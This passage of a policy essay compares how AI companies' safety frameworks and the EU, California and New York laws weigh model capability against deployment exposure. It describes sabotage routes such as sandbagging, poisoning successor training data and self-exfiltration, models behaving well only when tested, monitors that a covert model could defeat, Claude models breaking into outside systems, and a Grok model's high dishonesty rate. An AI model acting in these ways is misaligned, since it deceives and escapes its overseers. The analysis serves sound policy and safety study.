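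Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He says the new document's fundamental design principle is flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an October 2026 exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin similarly criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin added that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

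The argument from competition is convincing for misuse, because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to another. It is less convincing for sabotage inside Anthropic. Keeping Anthropic's models away from the code that trains their successors is just as useful even if a rival is careless. Competition still matters there because such restrictions slow research, but a company could accept the slowdown for only its most sensitive systems.

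### The risk model in the February report

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. The February report explains most clearly how the company thinks hazard and exposure combine. It describes the likelihood of harmful sabotage as "sensitive to model capabilities and usage patterns" and gives two contrasting cases.

In the first case, models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and people closely review everything they do. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely. In the second case, models routinely handle significant technical work with very little oversight, much as senior engineers do. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible". The exact likelihood would depend on how far the models had dangerous goals, even intermittent ones, and how closely anyone monitored them. The cases differ in both capability and autonomy. Anthropic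 thinks the two would increase together in practice, because a company with models as able as its research scientists would probably let them work alone.

The report measures severity by the increase in the chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage that would raise this chance by half or more. Suppose, with invented figures, that an act of sabotage raised the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe from 2% to 3%. Its expected harm would be half that of the original risk, even though nobody was hurt at the time. This kind of harm is much harder to count in logs than a deleted database.

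Anthropic listed eight routes to such harm. A model might do slightly worse work than it could across many safety research tasks, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, or sabotage particular safety projects. It might plant hidden flaws in code to help future misaligned models, or poison their training data. It might copy itself out of the company, or set up an unauthorised copy that keeps running inside. It might also sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Most of these routes require access to an AI company's systems, which a member of the public chatting with Claude cannot give it.

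For Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

### How the August report divides the risk

The next full *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), in August, focused on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. Anthropic had by then published a separate risk assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The August report's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. They distinguish misalignment Anthropic already knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and split the second kind into misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour.

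| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement before safeguards | Chance that safeguards prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The middle column is mostly about the model, and the right-hand column is mostly about its use. They overlap because "expected harm" also depends on a model's permissions. Only the judgement about pervasive misalignment is purely about the model's propensities.

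That judgement rests on four pieces of evidence. Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment unlikely based on each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones. It considers such misalignment somewhat unlikely based on each of the other two, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes and the training these models actually received. Together the four support "very unlikely", a stronger conclusion than any of them supports alone. This is reasonable if the four can fail separately, but evaluation awareness could undermine both the current alignment assessment and the assessments behind Anthropic's confidence in earlier models. The report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow.

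Anthropic also considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Much of the rest of the case depends on this claim, because a model that could hide its actions well enough could defeat both the tests of its behaviour and the monitoring of its work.

Anthropic's analysis of safeguards distinguishes reversible harm from irreversible harm. Much of the company's internal monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it examines a model's actions after they happen. Such monitoring can limit reversible harm, for instance by finding a flaw in code before anyone exploits it. To prevent irreversible harm, Anthropic needs measures that block an action before it happens. The report describes several, including sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach, reviews of proposed code changes, and, in internal deployments, classifiers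 (programs that recognise and stop dangerous actions).

In the report, Anthropic also judges catastrophic harm to be less likely from external use than from internal use, although customers vastly outnumber its staff. Much of the difference comes from what Claude is permitted to access. Many of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers involve AI development, and its staff give Claude access to that work.

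### Why the rating rose

In August Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later described in detail how Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests.

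The incidents were evidence about both parts of the risk. They showed that the models would take harmful actions in some situations where Anthropic had not expected real harm to be possible, and that a configuration error had given the models wider permissions than anyone intended by connecting them to the internet. Neither finding depended on the number of customers. An overall rating does not separate how much of the increase came from lower confidence in the models and how much from lower confidence in the company's control over them. The distinction matters because a model that is too ready to attack other systems needs different training, while an open connection has to be closed whichever model is using it.

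### Model 2 and internal deployment

Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company described it as a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview was in April. Staff used it heavily to write software, generate training data for other models and automate engineering work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's report also mentions a Model 1, broadly similar to Mythos 5, which the company did not expect to deploy widely even internally.

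Model 2 was not released to the public, but its exposure was still high because it helped produce the code and data that Anthropic uses to build its next models. The usage threshold is meant to cover these sensitive assets. Model 1, also unreleased, had capabilities similar to those of a released model but little exposure of any kind.

A model used only inside one company can still have many opportunities to act on misaligned goals. Suppose 1,000 employees each give an unreleased model 100 tasks on each of 250 working days, for a total of 25 million tasks a year. If the model takes a seriously misaligned action once in a million tasks, the company should expect 25 such actions a year, before accounting for safeguards. A rule that applies only at public release would not cover this internal use.

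Anthropic usually deploys its models internally before releasing them. It wrote in February that it had done so with Opus 4.6, as with its other frontier models. A test at release therefore comes after the model has had a chance to interfere with research, possibly including research on its own safety.

There are still good reasons to treat internal use more leniently. A company can see what its own staff do with a model, change the model's permissions quickly and switch it off. Anthropic admits that it knows less about how outsiders use Claude. Internal use also lets a company find faults before they affect millions of people. But these advantages depend on the company monitoring that use. Mowshowitz points to a part of the August report about unmonitored, unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. Such a deployment has the permissions that make internal use dangerous without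 the oversight that is supposed to compensate for them.

Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report must cover every model that is publicly deployed on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

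If Anthropic determines between Risk Reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's system cards accompany releases, so these rules may be the public's only assurance of hearing about a model like Model 2.

The rules have two gaps. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, and the model may have been in use for some time by then. The comparison with earlier models could also miss a gradual increase in risk if each new internal model posed only slightly more risk than the last one Anthropic analysed.

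Both rules require publication, but neither requires Anthropic to wait before using the model. The August report describes a company review at the right time, before internal deployment, but the policy sets no standard that a model must meet to pass it. The policy calls only for later Risk Reports to explain how Anthropic decided to deploy any such model between reports, and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

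### METR's reviews

Outsiders can check claims about internal use only if a company gives them access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done more of this checking on Anthropic than any other organisation in the public record of these reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

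METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage assessment of Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It disagreed mainly about propensity. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

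METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Like the deployment record that OpenAI proposes to use, this evidence from public use is useful for common faults but weak for rare or hidden ones. It is unavailable for a model that stays inside the company, so a reviewer has to rely on records that the company holds.

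The August report's section on misalignment received a more limited review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised the review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. Since the reviewers had no independent information about how Anthropic's staff used Model 2, their agreement is better evidence about the company's reasoning than about its exposure.

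METR had much more access when it reviewed the report's section on automated research, and came closer to disagreeing with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than before, that it had not reached its threshold of a doubled pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

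The disagreement has practical consequences under the policy. Once a model crosses this threshold, the policy requires an external review of any Risk Report that covers the model if the report's public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The two commitments to delay development also apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it, largely on evidence about how much its models speed up its own research.

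## The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements* (2025) compared the safety frameworks that AI companies had published by March 2025. One shared element was a commitment to halt deployment plans if a dangerous capability emerges before the right safeguards are in place. METR also noted that nobody agreed on what level of risk is acceptable.

Google, Meta and xAI have all revised their rules since. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. xAI makes the Grok models and is now SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, as Peers reports in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

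The three frameworks differ in what triggers action, whether the company measures propensity, how much exposure counts, and which deployment changes lead to a new assessment.

### Capability levels and threat scenarios

Google builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels. To set them, its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

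Staff test for these levels with "early warning evaluations", giving the model suitable tools and computing power. They also set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model could reach that level before its next assessment. If a model reaches none of the critical levels, Google deems its risk acceptable. Like OpenAI's framework, these rules do not cover common faults that require no special capability. Google leaves those to its other safety practices.

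A model reaches one of the two critical levels for AI research only if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" so much that progress runs substantially faster than it did historically. It reaches the other, whether or not anyone has used it, if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

Google's threshold for misalignment is a tracked level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its deployment, and evade basic oversight well enough, that without further safeguards Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control." Like Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings, this one doesn't depend on whether the model is inclined to undermine control. It also doesn't depend on how much work or access people have given the model, whereas Anthropic's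 does.

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, and for each one its experts write threat scenarios that describe how a model could help bring it about. In one scenario, an AI system helps attackers break into a company with typical security and steal its most valuable data, at far lower cost than before. Meta then identifies the capabilities and propensities that would make each scenario possible and designs tests for them.

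Meta rates a model High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It rates a model Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if the model's deployment would be essential to a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Under the first version of the framework, High meant "do not release" and Critical meant "stop". Meta can now proceed in either case once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

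Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreparable. Harm that builds up slowly across many users would usually fail the last condition. Meta leaves such harm to other company processes.

For loss of control, Meta tracks the failure of two controls instead of trying to list the possible catastrophes. The controls are the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation, and many of the catastrophes would have to get past them.

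xAI publishes no comparable levels. It assesses four areas of risk (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation) and proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable. The framework mentions "risk tiers" without defining them. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the published framework gives no figures for those thresholds, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

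### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI used to have a rare numerical limit on a propensity. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 made a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK a condition of deployment. xAI's revision of December 2025 kept the limit. The June 2026 version contains neither this limit nor any other numerical threshold.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) introduced a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally to learn what the model believes, then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and compare the answers. The situations include professional communication, reporting statistics and requests for disinformation. According to a summary of the paper, most of the leading models among the 30 tested lied under pressure.

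xAI counted a question towards the dishonesty rate only if the model had a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it. Evasive answers did not count, nor did questions on which the model had no settled view. A rate of 49% would therefore have met the limit even if the model had answered few of the remaining questions honestly.

Six days after the date on the August framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model, above the limit. xAI released the model anyway. It said the model was intended for coding and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns".

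This argument from exposure could be sound, because a model with a high rate of lying on a benchmark might tell few lies in practice if people rarely put it in similar situations. But xAI had run MASK without the software that lets the model work as a coding agent. The 71.9% therefore described the chat use that xAI expected to be rare. It did not show how often the model would lie about its programming work, for example by reporting that a test had passed when it had not. xAI also acknowledged in the model card that people could use the model for general chat, but did not estimate how many would.

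*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post in Stein-Perlman's newsletter AI Lab Watch, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The benchmark is also an imperfect measure of ordinary misalignment, because a model that supplies disinformation on request is following the user's instructions, which is closer to misuse. xAI suggested that the high rate came partly from training the model to answer every request without clear criminal intent, in which case the score partly measured compliance with user requests.

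Even a perfect honesty benchmark would leave out most of what determines harm in use. It doesn't reveal how often users create the kind of pressure it tests, what a lie costs, or whether anyone checks the answer. Take two invented models:

| | Lies when under pressure | Tasks | Share of tasks with such pressure | Expected lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 40% | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 |
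| Coding agent | 20% | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |

A limit on the benchmark rate alone would favour the coding agent, which has half the benchmark rate and a tenth of the tasks but lies five times as often.

xAI still measures dishonesty. On a version called MASK-Rectified, xAI reported a rate of 1.90% for Grok 4.6, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. The new grading doesn't count answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, so these figures aren't comparable with the 71.9%. The rate almost tripled between the two models but remained low, and xAI attached no limit to it.

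### Propensity at Meta and Google

Of the five companies, Meta now comes closest to setting a numerical limit on propensity. Its limits apply only after a model passes a capability checkpoint, such as reliably completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours or more. Leading models can now do much longer tasks, so most new frontier models should pass this checkpoint. Meta's two example limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment.

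The MASK limit is a minimum, so a higher score must mean more honesty, and a model that lied on 60% of the questions could still pass. That limit is more lenient than xAI's old one. Meta describes the figures as illustrative and open to revision, and combines the results with other evidence in an overall judgement.

Meta tests propensity because a model's ability to contribute to a threat scenario doesn't show whether it is likely to do so once deployed. It tests capability first because a bad propensity matters less for catastrophic harm in a model that can't act on it.

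Google sets no figure for propensity but sometimes gives it more weight. For a model at the tracked level for misalignment, Google can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. Evidence of good behaviour can therefore be enough by itself. At the critical levels for AI research, Google considers propensity together with its safeguards, and the framework does not list good behaviour alone as grounds for approval.

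It makes sense to demand more when the possible harm is greater. But a model reaches the tracked level because it is good at working out its situation and getting around oversight. Those abilities could also help it recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. So Google can rely on propensity alone for models whose propensities may be unusually hard to measure.

### Where exposure enters

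A safety case, in Google's framework, is an argument that others can assess, showing how the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Whether Google needs one depends on both the model's capability and the deployment:

| Level the model has reached | Before external deployment | Before internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | No further assessment under the framework | No further assessment under the framework |
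| Tracked level for weapons | Assessment of remaining risk | Not required |
| Tracked level for misalignment | Assessment of remaining risk | Assessment of remaining risk, if the use is high-risk |
| Critical level for misuse | Assessment with a safety case | Not required |
| Critical level for AI research | Assessment with a safety case | Assessment with a safety case, if the use is high-risk |

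Google defines high-risk internal deployment by the kind of work, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. OpenAI's corresponding rule for cyber-capable models refers to "large-scale" internal deployment. Under Google's definition, a deployment in which ten engineers let a model rewrite the company's access controls could be high-risk, while one in which thousands of employees used it to summarise meetings probably would not be. Google's criterion seems better for sabotage, because the damage depends more on the model's permissions than on the number of users.

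However, Google's only level specifically for misalignment is a tracked one, so a model that could seriously undermine human control would not need a safety case unless it had also reached a critical level. The requirements for deployment safeguards also do not prevent Google from developing any of these models further.

When Google judges the remaining risk, it can also consider the scope of a deployment, since a small private release may be much less dangerous than a public one. Its possible safeguards against misalignment include limiting what a model can access.

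Meta considers exposure earlier, when it prepares a model for testing. It distinguishes five forms of deployment: internal use, release to vetted outsiders, trials with a small percentage of users, wide release in Meta's products, and publication of the weights. For cybersecurity, staff test the base model if Meta plans only internal use. If people will use the model through an app or API, staff add tools and supporting software before the cybersecurity tests. If outsiders will be able to train the model further, staff first do such training themselves.

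If the model then solves at least 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High for that form of deployment. It won't deploy the model in that form until it has completed harder tests. The same weights could therefore be rated Moderate for use inside Meta and High for open release.

This approach works well for misuse because the form of release determines what an attacker can do with a model. It is less informative about misalignment. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely under any form of deployment, including internal use, but two internal deployments can carry very different risks if one model drafts documents and the other can edit its successor's training code.

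Meta recognises that people could lose the ability to oversee AI as organisations come to depend on it. It lists this among scenarios that need more research, whereas Anthropic has already made heavy reliance part of a threshold.

xAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether to accept a risk. It may reserve a model's full functions for trusted partners and government agencies, or offer businesses features that it withholds from consumers. These are real controls on reach and permissions, but the framework doesn't specify when xAI must use them.

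### When a deployment changes

Google reassesses a model mainly when its capability changes. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external deployment. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has materially improved in capability or performance and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Gaining 100 million users, or permission to send email, would not require another full assessment unless the change made the model more capable.

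Other parts of the framework could catch some of these changes. Google periodically reassesses models at the tracked level for misalignment and may update an assessment after learning of incidents. Any external deployment of a model at a tracked or critical level also needs prior approval. But Google doesn't explain when a change to an existing product counts as a new deployment.

Meta is more explicit about permissions. It commits to updating its published report on a model if changed circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment. Its two examples are a major incident and a deployment with "more affordances", such as a move from closed to open release. New tools or software that materially increase dangerous capabilities can also require a new report. Growth in the number of users is not among the examples, and Meta treats wide release in its products as a single category, whether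 a million people use the model or a billion.

xAI promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between these, it "may" run smaller evaluations when it updates a model, after a serious incident, when a model's use or integration into xAI's systems materially increases risk, or when its reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold. The list covers changes in exposure better than Google's does, but xAI has not committed to acting on it.

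For example, xAI first offered Grok 4.6 to developers and in coding tools and office software, and planned to add it later to its consumer apps and the social network X. That expansion would bring the same model a different and probably much larger audience. Under the framework, xAI could reassess the model before the expansion but would not have to.

### Open weights

A developer's access limits, usage limits, filters and monitoring apply only to copies of a model on its own servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, connect it to any tools and leave it working for as long as they like. The developer can't recall these copies or see their logs, so it can't count misaligned actions or notice the early signs of a hidden fault.

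The developer can still reduce the hazard before releasing a model's weights, but the effects of training it to behave well may not last. Google warns that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards trained into a model. Meta assumes that attackers will retrain an open model. Removing a capability is more promising than teaching the model to refuse, if the capability is hard to restore.

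Suppose a developer removes material on cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 80% to 60%. The model now fails twice as much of the test. But if the developer's previous open model scored 30%, the new release still gives the public far more hacking ability than the old one.

Some of that ability would probably come from general programming skill. xAI observes in the Grok 4.6 model card that models with advanced coding skills are also better at attacking and defending computer systems. A developer could not remove those coding skills without making the model less useful. Weaker hacking skills would limit the damage a misaligned copy could do, but would not make it misbehave less often.

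Open release has a safety benefit too, because outside researchers can examine the model directly. Meta argues that this will improve methods of evaluating risk. The researchers could also find a dangerous propensity that the developer missed. The developer could then publish a corrected version, but people who already downloaded the original could keep using it.

### The five companies compared

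The table covers each company's main framework. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework pays more attention to growth in use.

| Company | What triggers action | Is propensity measured? | Do reach, permissions or autonomy count? | What leads to a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in three categories | Yes, as possible evidence that safeguards are sufficient; no limit | Mainly when judging safeguards; large-scale internal use also triggers a rule for cyber-capable models | A significant change in deployment, if it could create a capability risk not yet addressed |
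| Anthropic | Capability thresholds for weapons; thresholds that depend partly on use for AI research and misalignment | Yes, in Risk Reports; no limit | Yes; reliance, access and autonomy are part of the misalignment threshold | A Risk Report every three to six months; an extra analysis if an internal model poses significantly more risk |
| Google | Tracked and critical capability levels, one of which depends on use | Yes; good behaviour can be sufficient at the tracked level for misalignment | Yes, when judging remaining risk; high-risk internal use needs approval at some levels | Mainly a material gain in capability; also periodic reviews at the tracked level for misalignment |
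| Meta | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Yes, with example limits after a capability checkpoint | The form of release affects testing and ratings | New tools, wider permissions or an incident, if the risk changes materially |
| xAI | The company's judgement that a risk is unacceptable; no published figures | Yes; no limit since June 2026 | Yes, through optional tiers of access and the scale of possible harm | A yearly assessment; optional reviews when use or integration increases risk |

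## The EU AI Act and the laws of California and New York

Three laws now apply, or soon will, to the release of the most advanced models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Companies cannot rewrite these laws as they can their own safety frameworks, which all five have revised at least once. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in one revision.

All three laws identify these models mainly by how much computing power developers used to train them, a rough measure of capability. The EU Act also has separate rules for certain uses of AI, and it lets regulators consider how many customers a model has. The state laws have no such provision, but they require large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally.

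Not all of these rules apply yet. The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Law | Already applies | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on nine practices; rules for general-purpose models, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Rules for high-risk systems, on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| SB 53 | Safety rules, since 1 January 2026 | First yearly review of its definitions, due by 1 January 2027 |
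| RAISE Act | No duties yet | The whole law, on 1 January 2027 |

### Uses and capabilities in the EU Act

The EU Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025). A system is a finished product, such as a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model is the trained network inside such a product, and the same model could also power a chatbot or a coding tool.

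A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing people's credit. If a company uses the same model in one product that writes advertisements and another that ranks job applicants, only the second is high-risk. Its provider will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it.

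This rule addresses only part of exposure. The list covers settings where a mistake could badly hurt someone, but it doesn't account for how many people a system affects or how long it works unsupervised. For example, a tool that ranks 50 applicants for one employer is on the list, while a general office assistant with 50 million users may not be.

The intended use also matters more than the actual use. If a customer turns an office assistant into a hiring tool, the customer takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original developer normally has to supply information and technical access, but under the latest amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

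Those amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, moved them to December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text, explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55, on the most capable general-purpose models, so the part of the Act based on capability already applies, ahead of the rules for listed high-risk uses.

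### The compute threshold and Annex XIII

Providers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model has "systemic risk". Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, sets out two ways a model can get this status.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can contest this presumption, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the challenge must rest on the model's capabilities, so having few customers is not enough.

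The other is for the Commission, the EU's executive, to decide that a model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Several concern the model and its training, including the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). The rest cover all three parts of exposure, and include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its number of registered end-users and its reach (Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex).

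Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have had access to it. This is a low threshold for a popular product, but a model that reaches it meets only one criterion, and the Commission must weigh all the criteria before it designates a model. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

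High exposure can therefore bring a model under the stricter rules, but low exposure can't exempt one. This makes sense for a model that could do great harm in a small deployment, a risk Shevlane and colleagues had warned about.

The definition of systemic risk is open to some dispute. In the Future of Life Institute's annotated text, it is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or harmful effects. This definition combines hazard with exposure. The provider of a popular but unremarkable model could argue that the model poses no systemic risk, however many users it has, because its capabilities are ordinary. The Commission could reply that Article 51 allows it to act on impact alone.

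### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

A provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists sources of risk, separating a model's capabilities from its propensities, and both from its "affordances" and other circumstances of its use.

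| Source of risk | Examples | Before placing the model on the market | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Attacking computer systems, evading human oversight, automating AI research | Test the model in ways that draw out its full ability, and compare the results with risk tiers | Reassess if more training, or more computing power when the model runs, materially changes what it can do |
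| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent, deception, lawlessness, unreliability | Test for them where relevant to a risk; the provider may also include them in its risk tiers | Reassess if the model's tendencies materially change |
| Affordances and other circumstances | Access to tools, level of human oversight, release strategy, number of users | Test with tools and software like those in the expected use, and include the circumstances in risk scenarios | Reassess if new tools, or new uses or integrations, materially undermine the case for accepting the risk |

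A signatory begins by identifying the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory has to add safeguards. It must then repeat the process until the risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a signatory has to do this for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run.

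The method is close to the expected-harm arithmetic, but it again gives priority to capability when determining whether risk is acceptable. Signatories must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. A company could follow the Code with tiers that don't mention permissions or users.

Exposure has more effect after release. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed model. A company could therefore need a new assessment before giving a chatbot access to customers' email accounts.

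Growth in use differs from changes a company makes deliberately, because the company may notice only afterwards that its users have tripled or that they now rely on a model for work it wasn't meant to do. The Code then allows it a reasonable time to update the report. For the most capable models, signatories also send an updated report at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged, whereas OpenAI's compliance document requires only that capabilities have not materially changed.

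The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office could learn from these reports about harm that the tests had missed, but not about the many small faults that never become serious incidents.

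### Which models and risks the state laws cover

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

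New York now uses the same two figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She thought the original act's duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original also had a cost test, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* puts at $100 million in computing costs for training.

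The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance. It may also tend to cover companies with many customers, but it is a poor measure of a model's reach because the revenue can come from any part of the business.

The two laws define "catastrophic risk" in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including its storage and internal use, will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

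- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition includes both likelihood and autonomy. A developer can't assess the risk of an unsupervised crime without considering how much supervision the model has. Yet the laws require a large developer's framework to set thresholds only for whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, not for misbehaviour, permissions or use.

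Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The laws are much less clear about what happens when the same model gains permissions or users. The developer's own framework explains when it considers a model substantially modified, so the developer largely decides whether such a change counts.

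### Internal use

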